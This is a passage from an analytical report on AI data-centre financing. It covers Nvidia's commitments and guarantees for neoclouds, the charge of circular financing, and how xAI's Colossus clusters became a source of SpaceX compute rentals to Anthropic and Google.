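Nvidia has since turned this kind of promise into a programme. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) describes a take-or-pay commitment that guarantees a neocloud a minimum income from its GPUs. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any revenue above the minimum.

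Suppose the minimum is $2.00 per GPU-hour and Nvidia's share of the excess is 30% (both figures are invented). If the market price is $2.50, the neocloud rents to an ordinary customer, pays Nvidia 15 cents and keeps $2.35. If the price falls to $1.50, the neocloud can sell the hour to Nvidia for $2.00. In the earlier single-GPU example, an owner with cheap debt and a six-year chip breaks even at $1.85, so $2.00 would cover all its costs. An owner with expensive debt and a four-year chip needs $2.60 to break even and would still lose money.

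When Nvidia agrees to buy capacity from a neocloud, the neocloud remains free to choose its customers. Nvidia (2026) says in its filing for the quarter to July that a neocloud can stop supplying it at any time and sell the capacity to someone else at a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity. But the neocloud has to buy Nvidia's equipment to get the deal, which limits its choice of supplier.

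Tunguz puts Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data centre leases at $102 billion in November 2026, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds. The $102 billion total greatly overstates Nvidia's support for neoclouds. In July, Nvidia's commitments included $29 billion of cloud services for its own research, $25 billion of leases mainly for its own engineering work, and $20 billion of leases that it expected to pass on to other companies.

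Nvidia's commitments in July totaled $74 billion, or $110 billion including its $36 billion of agreements with neoclouds. If the later $102 billion figure also includes such agreements, as Tunguz says, Nvidia's commitments fell slightly over the quarter; otherwise, they grew by more than a third.

The fall in Nvidia's neocloud agreements from $36 billion to $32 billion is mildly encouraging. Nvidia had no payments due on them before its next financial year, so the most likely explanation is that neoclouds found other customers for some of the capacity.

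### Nvidia as guarantor

Nvidia also promises to pay data centre leases if the tenant defaults. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that these guarantees could reach $118 billion, of which up to $105 billion is connected with OpenAI.

Nvidia's July filing confirms the $105 billion in guarantees, which cover only part of the rent and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, is building the campus, and an OpenAI affiliate will lease about 4.25 GW of computing capacity there. The guarantees start in nine phases as the leases begin, with the first due in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. They end early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating.

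The campus will give OpenAI a very large site without Microsoft, Oracle or any other hyperscaler as its landlord. In exchange, OpenAI will give up the freedom to install AMD's chips or Google's TPUs there, because the site can contain only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

The guarantees for neoclouds are much smaller but may be growing quickly. They totalled $3.5 billion in July, and the neoclouds had set aside $712 million to cover part of that. If all of the $13 billion is for similar companies, the total nearly quadrupled in three months. EconoTimes had earlier reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit support for an Nscale data centre for Anthropic, which could explain some of the increase.

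Nvidia can afford these promises at present. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, so the $118 billion ceiling is less than two quarters' profit. But a default by OpenAI or a large neocloud would probably come during a slump in AI spending, when Nvidia's sales would also be falling.

### Why Nvidia supports neoclouds

Tunguz argues that Nvidia's best defence against the hyperscalers' custom chips is a wide range of customers that don't design their own. Without neoclouds, it would sell mostly to companies that could demand lower prices by threatening to switch. The exclusivity clause in Ohio supports this view, since Nvidia is accepting a large credit risk in return for keeping rival chips out.

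Neoclouds have some bargaining power with Nvidia because it has good reason to keep several of them in business, though not to save any particular one. CoreWeave is harder to replace than Lambda or Crusoe because it is larger. If Google's and Amazon's chips took a larger share of the market, Nvidia would have even more reason to help neoclouds.

### The charge of circular financing

Critics say Nvidia is financing its own sales. In the simplest case, it invests in a company that spends the money on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia records revenue that began as its own cash. A guarantee from Nvidia can have a similar effect without Nvidia putting up cash, because it lets a customer borrow when lenders would otherwise refuse. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost billions of dollars when many of those customers failed.

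In the Nscale deal, some of Nvidia's money could return to it through two other companies. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it also owns part of Nscale. Anthropic has promised to pay Nscale, which is likely to spend much of the money on Nvidia's systems and may house them in a building that Nvidia guarantees. But Anthropic's commitment to Nscale is more than four times Nvidia's investment in Anthropic, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

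Concern about Nvidia's financing deals grew in July 2026. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee in Ohio and a separate deal to finance $350 billion of chip purchases by OpenAI. The price of insurance against an Nvidia default had its biggest one-day rise since active trading in it began in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had settled on $105 billion by mid-August.

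Nvidia's accounts partly support the critics. In the six months to July 2026 it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, equal to 24% of its revenue. A year earlier the figure was $1.2 billion, or 1.4%. These purchases include stakes in suppliers and other companies that buy few of its chips, so Nvidia financed well under 24% of its sales this way. But after such a large increase, it can no longer dismiss its investments as trivial.

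Another common criticism, that Nvidia gives buyers outside the hyperscalers more time to pay, is weaker. Tunguz (2026) made this argument in August, calculating that Nvidia's customers were taking 60 days to pay, up from 45. But Nvidia states in its filing that it offers its longest payment terms to customers with investment-grade credit ratings. CoreWeave's bonds are junk-rated, so it wouldn't normally qualify.

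Nvidia defends its agreements by saying they remove obstacles to demand that already exists. It says that finding land, power and buildings is a critical stage of AI construction, and that the agreements help start-ups, researchers and ordinary businesses get computing power. Rents have risen for old chips as well as new ones, which supports this account. Outside investors are also taking part. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and others had joined Nvidia to raise $500 billion for its customers, with computing equipment as collateral.

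The evidence points to a financing risk more than to fake demand. People are using the GPUs, but some of the companies paying for them depend on investors, including Nvidia. Nvidia's support makes a single neocloud less likely to fail, but it also makes a general slump more damaging. Raveni, the GlobalData analyst whom Gibson quotes, warned that suppliers' support spreads the financing risk, so weak demand could cause losses for everyone from chip makers to lenders.

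### Nvidia's stricter terms

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, also became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang left in November 2026. Later that month she said Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in its support. Tunguz reports that she wants neoclouds to bring their own capital and buildings with power already connected. *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026) adds that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

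Kress called this a clarification of existing terms, and the staged guarantees in the July filing are consistent with that. But she told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help. Technopolis News cites reports that she had resisted Huang's larger deals and cut the Ohio guarantee herself.

Tunguz links the tighter terms to the dip in non-hyperscale customers' share of Nvidia's data centre sales, from 45% to 44%. That is doubtful because the quarter ended more than three weeks before Kress spoke. Any effect should appear in 2027 and would probably hurt small neoclouds most. Stricter terms would favour CoreWeave and Nebius over newer rivals, because companies that can already supply their own money and a powered building need Nvidia's help least.

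### Competition authorities

The French competition authority has come closest to criticising these ties. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and about Nvidia's investments in AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The opinion came from a market study and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law.

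US Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that the hyperscalers Microsoft, Amazon and Google had similar arrangements. They had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic on terms that required the labs to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. The staff described possible harms to competition but did not allege a violation.

No authority appears to have ruled on Nvidia's stakes in neoclouds or its guarantees for them. China's regulator made a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had violated antitrust law, but it concerned Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. A regulator would find it hard to decide whether to restrict Nvidia's support for neoclouds, because that support ties them to Nvidia but also helps them compete with the hyperscalers.

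## What did xAI's Colossus show about building outside the hyperscalers?

Neoclouds usually need customers' contracts before they can borrow and build. Elon Musk's xAI initially planned instead to fill its own data centres with GPUs and train its own model, Grok, on them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, until SpaceX bought it in February 2026. It probably had the least compute of the five leading labs at the end of 2025, but it could decide for itself how to use its chips.

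### The first Colossus

xAI trained an earlier version of Grok on GPUs it rented from Oracle. In 2024 the two companies discussed a much larger deal, reportedly worth $10 billion, but Musk decided that xAI could build faster by itself. It took over a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, which saved it the time needed to put up a building. The company says it had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs running there after 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said a cluster of that size would normally take about four years to plan and install.

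Power was harder to find than a building. The local grid could at first supply only a fraction of the roughly 150 MW the cluster needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood nearby, objected to the pollution, which includes formaldehyde and the nitrogen oxides that form smog. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines on the site, for which xAI had no air permit. xAI argued that temporary turbines didn't need one in their first year. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines that July, but objections continued as xAI expanded, and Clubic's *SpaceX : l'IA « Colossus » au cœur d'un data center géant* (2026) mentions a pollution complaint over the data centres.

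xAI therefore built quickly partly because it used an empty factory and partly because it ran turbines before the county had approved them. A neocloud might find another empty factory, but its lenders may not accept the legal risk of unpermitted turbines.

Investors paid for most of Colossus. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. At $50,000 per GPU, including servers and networking, the first 100,000 GPUs would have cost about $5 billion, or most of the May round. xAI had very little revenue at the time, so few lenders would have financed the project based on its customers.

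### Colossus 2 and the merger with SpaceX

In 2025 xAI began building Colossus 2, a group of data centres in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi. It reportedly arranged $20 billion through a separate company that would buy the GPUs and lease them to xAI. Nvidia reportedly agreed to invest up to $2 billion in that company. Epoch AI notes that outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centres, so even xAI did not fully own all of its compute.

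The cost soon exceeded xAI's income. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, puts the AI business's capital expenditure at $12.7 billion in 2025, about four times its revenue of $3.2 billion. The business, which includes the social network X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. In the first three months of the year, SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on AI infrastructure, more than its total revenue of $4.7 billion. Its satellite internet business, Starlink, had an operating income of $4.4 billion in 2025, which would have covered only about a third of that year's AI capital expenditure. Most of the money had to come from investors and lenders, who were probably more willing to fund a rocket and satellite company than a loss-making AI lab.

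The spending bought a lot of capacity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX had 1.4 GW of compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. That was not far behind CoreWeave's 1.7 GW in September.

*SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) gives SpaceX's target as up to 20 GW by the end of 2027, with about 15 GW as the more realistic figure. Even 15 GW would be more than ten times SpaceX's capacity in mid-2026. According to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, Musk has put rocket engineers in charge of the data centres, and they are moving away from his fast-build approach.

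### Why SpaceX began renting out its chips

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which by then had more than 220,000 GPUs. Bloomberg reported in June that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the problems. SpaceX wanted to link Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but the connection was too slow and the network equipment was ageing. Colossus 1 also had several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites used only Blackwell, a more recent design.

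Both problems matter most in training, when thousands of GPUs work on one model and repeatedly exchange results. A slow link or an old chip makes all the other GPUs wait. Serving a finished model to users is easier to divide, because separate groups of GPUs can handle separate requests. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for serving Claude. A site that was poor for training Grok could therefore still be valuable to Anthropic.

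The report also casts doubt on the claim in SpaceX's prospectus that the company had deployed the first "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". SpaceX had about 1 GW across its clusters in early 2026. If that total included Colossus 1 and engineers couldn't link that site properly to the others, the capacity that could train a single model was well short of a gigawatt.

SpaceX gave a more flattering explanation in its prospectus. It described the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity" and said it could rent out some chips while training Grok 5 on Colossus 2. Musk called the deal a 180-day lease, said SpaceX had asked for the short term, and added that "we might need it back" if compute became very scarce.

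These accounts are compatible, since Colossus 1 could be both a poor training site and a useful reserve. But the technical problems can't explain why renting kept growing, because Anthropic's contract soon covered part of Colossus 2, which had the uniform chips that SpaceX wanted for training. A shortage of researchers may partly explain the growth. The Information reported in June that xAI's pre-training team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model, had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year.

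### The contracts with Anthropic and Google

The Anthropic contract more than doubled between June and October 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's June prospectus with Anthropic's October filing for its own listing. Google signed separately on 5 June, and *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, also by Cape Fear Advisors, takes the terms of that deal from SpaceX's filings.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
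|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| GPUs | About 325,000 | Perhaps 550,000–800,000 | About 110,000 |
| Latest end date | May 2029 | During 2029 | June 2029 |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
| Either side can give 90 days' notice | After three months | From January and March 2027 | After 31 December 2026 |

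The GPU range for October is a rough estimate. The low end applies if Anthropic pays Google's price for the additional chips, and the high end applies if it still pays its own June price. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity in December.

The totals are maximums. If Anthropic gave notice on both of its agreements as early as possible, one would end in early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, and it would owe at most about $19 billion from December onwards. Google could leave after paying about $5.5 billion at the full rate. If SpaceX missed a 30 September delivery deadline by more than a month, Google could also cancel, or take fewer chips for a lower fee.

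SpaceX's accounts support the same caution. The company reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud contracts it signed in the second quarter, although the Anthropic and Google deals alone were worth up to about $75 billion. The smaller figure most likely includes only revenue that customers can't cancel.

When the US securities regulator asked SpaceX why it hadn't filed the Anthropic agreements in full, SpaceX argued that the right to cancel them meant it wasn't substantially dependent on them, and that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else. The October terms make the revenue a little safer because neither side can give notice before January, but the notice period is still 90 days.

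A smaller customer, the open-source AI developer Reflection AI, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July, or up to $6.3 billion in total, according to Clubic.

### Why Google seems to pay twice as much

Google's $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs works out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, assuming 730 hours in a month, and Anthropic's June terms work out to $5.30. Both are far above the roughly $2.30 that CoreWeave seems to earn, but the chips and terms differ too much for a direct comparison.

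Much of the price gap between Google and Anthropic probably comes from the age of the chips. Musk said in 2025 that about 30,000 of the GPUs at Colossus 1 were GB200s, a Blackwell model rated at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, and most of the rest were H100s or the similar H200s. If Anthropic's other 105,000 GPUs under the June terms and all of Google's were also Blackwells, Anthropic was paying about $3.20 per H100-equivalent hour and Google about $4.60. Adjusting for chip speed in this way reduces Google's premium from more than 100% to about 40%.

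The fees also pay for more than GPUs. Anthropic's package includes ordinary processors, very large storage systems and fast networking, according to the June prospectus as quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX*. Google's fee also covers processors and memory, but perhaps in different amounts.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter and said it cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but the sum almost exactly matches what SpaceX earned from its largest customer. SpaceX's prices are therefore high partly because it had GPUs ready during a shortage, and it may not be able to charge as much once more capacity is available.

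### How much of SpaceX's revenue comes from compute?

SpaceX's revenue reached $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of it, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Sell compute because we can’t compete*, goes further and claims that SpaceX gets more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. The third-quarter figures don't support this. 黄 (2026), in *SpaceX“神秘大客户”揭晓*, reports that the AI unit earned $7.56 billion, or 52% of SpaceX's revenue. Of that, $7.02 billion, or 48% of SpaceX's revenue, came from AI infrastructure and "solutions", a category that also includes Grok and Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had bought. Rental income was therefore less than half of revenue, though Anthropic's share alone was more than a third.

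The claim may well come true in the fourth quarter. If Anthropic paid its third-quarter monthly average in October and November and the full $3.1 billion in December, while Google and Reflection paid their full fees, rentals would bring in about $9.7 billion. In the third quarter, SpaceX earned $9.5 billion from everyone except Anthropic, including some rent from Google and Reflection.

Musk's view of renting out computing capacity has changed along with the revenue. He was reluctant at first, but SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. In November, Udinmwen reports, Musk told SpaceX's engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence and warned that renting them out might be more profitable than developing new AI. He also gave less priority to internal projects such as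 Grok Imagine, which generates images and video.

### Could another newcomer do the same?

xAI started in 2023, and within three years it had almost as much compute as the largest neocloud. With enough money, a company outside the five hyperscalers can evidently build at the scale that frontier labs need. The result was useful to another lab too. When demand for Claude outran Anthropic's long-term supply, SpaceX could offer it hundreds of thousands of GPUs within months, and Anthropic no longer had to wait for Amazon or Google to build more.

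Few newcomers could raise that much money, as Musk himself argues. In October he wrote that debt markets "have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and predicted that many of the 200 or more neoclouds would fail or merge. He was promoting SpaceX at the time, but the yields on CoreWeave's bonds suggest he was at least partly right. He also said that month that SpaceX had raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs. CoreWeave, which had much larger contracts, owed $46.9 billion in total.

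SpaceX has more control over its chips than most neoclouds have over theirs. It can give 90 days' notice, take back the GPUs and use them for Grok, while CoreWeave has no frontier model of its own to train. But other companies now use much of the capacity. If Blackwell chips need about 2 kW each, including cooling, Anthropic's June contract and Google's together took roughly 0.7 GW, or half of what SpaceX had in the second quarter. Anthropic has since ordered much more, and Musk's November remarks suggest that he would be reluctant to give up the rent.

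Anthropic may be the one to leave. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it plans to set up its own data centres. Anthropic has also said it will replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, an inference from SpaceX's expensive and easily cancelled contracts. Anthropic will probably stay longer if its other suppliers are late. SpaceX would struggle to find anyone except OpenAI or a hyperscaler to replace Anthropic at $3.1 billion a month.
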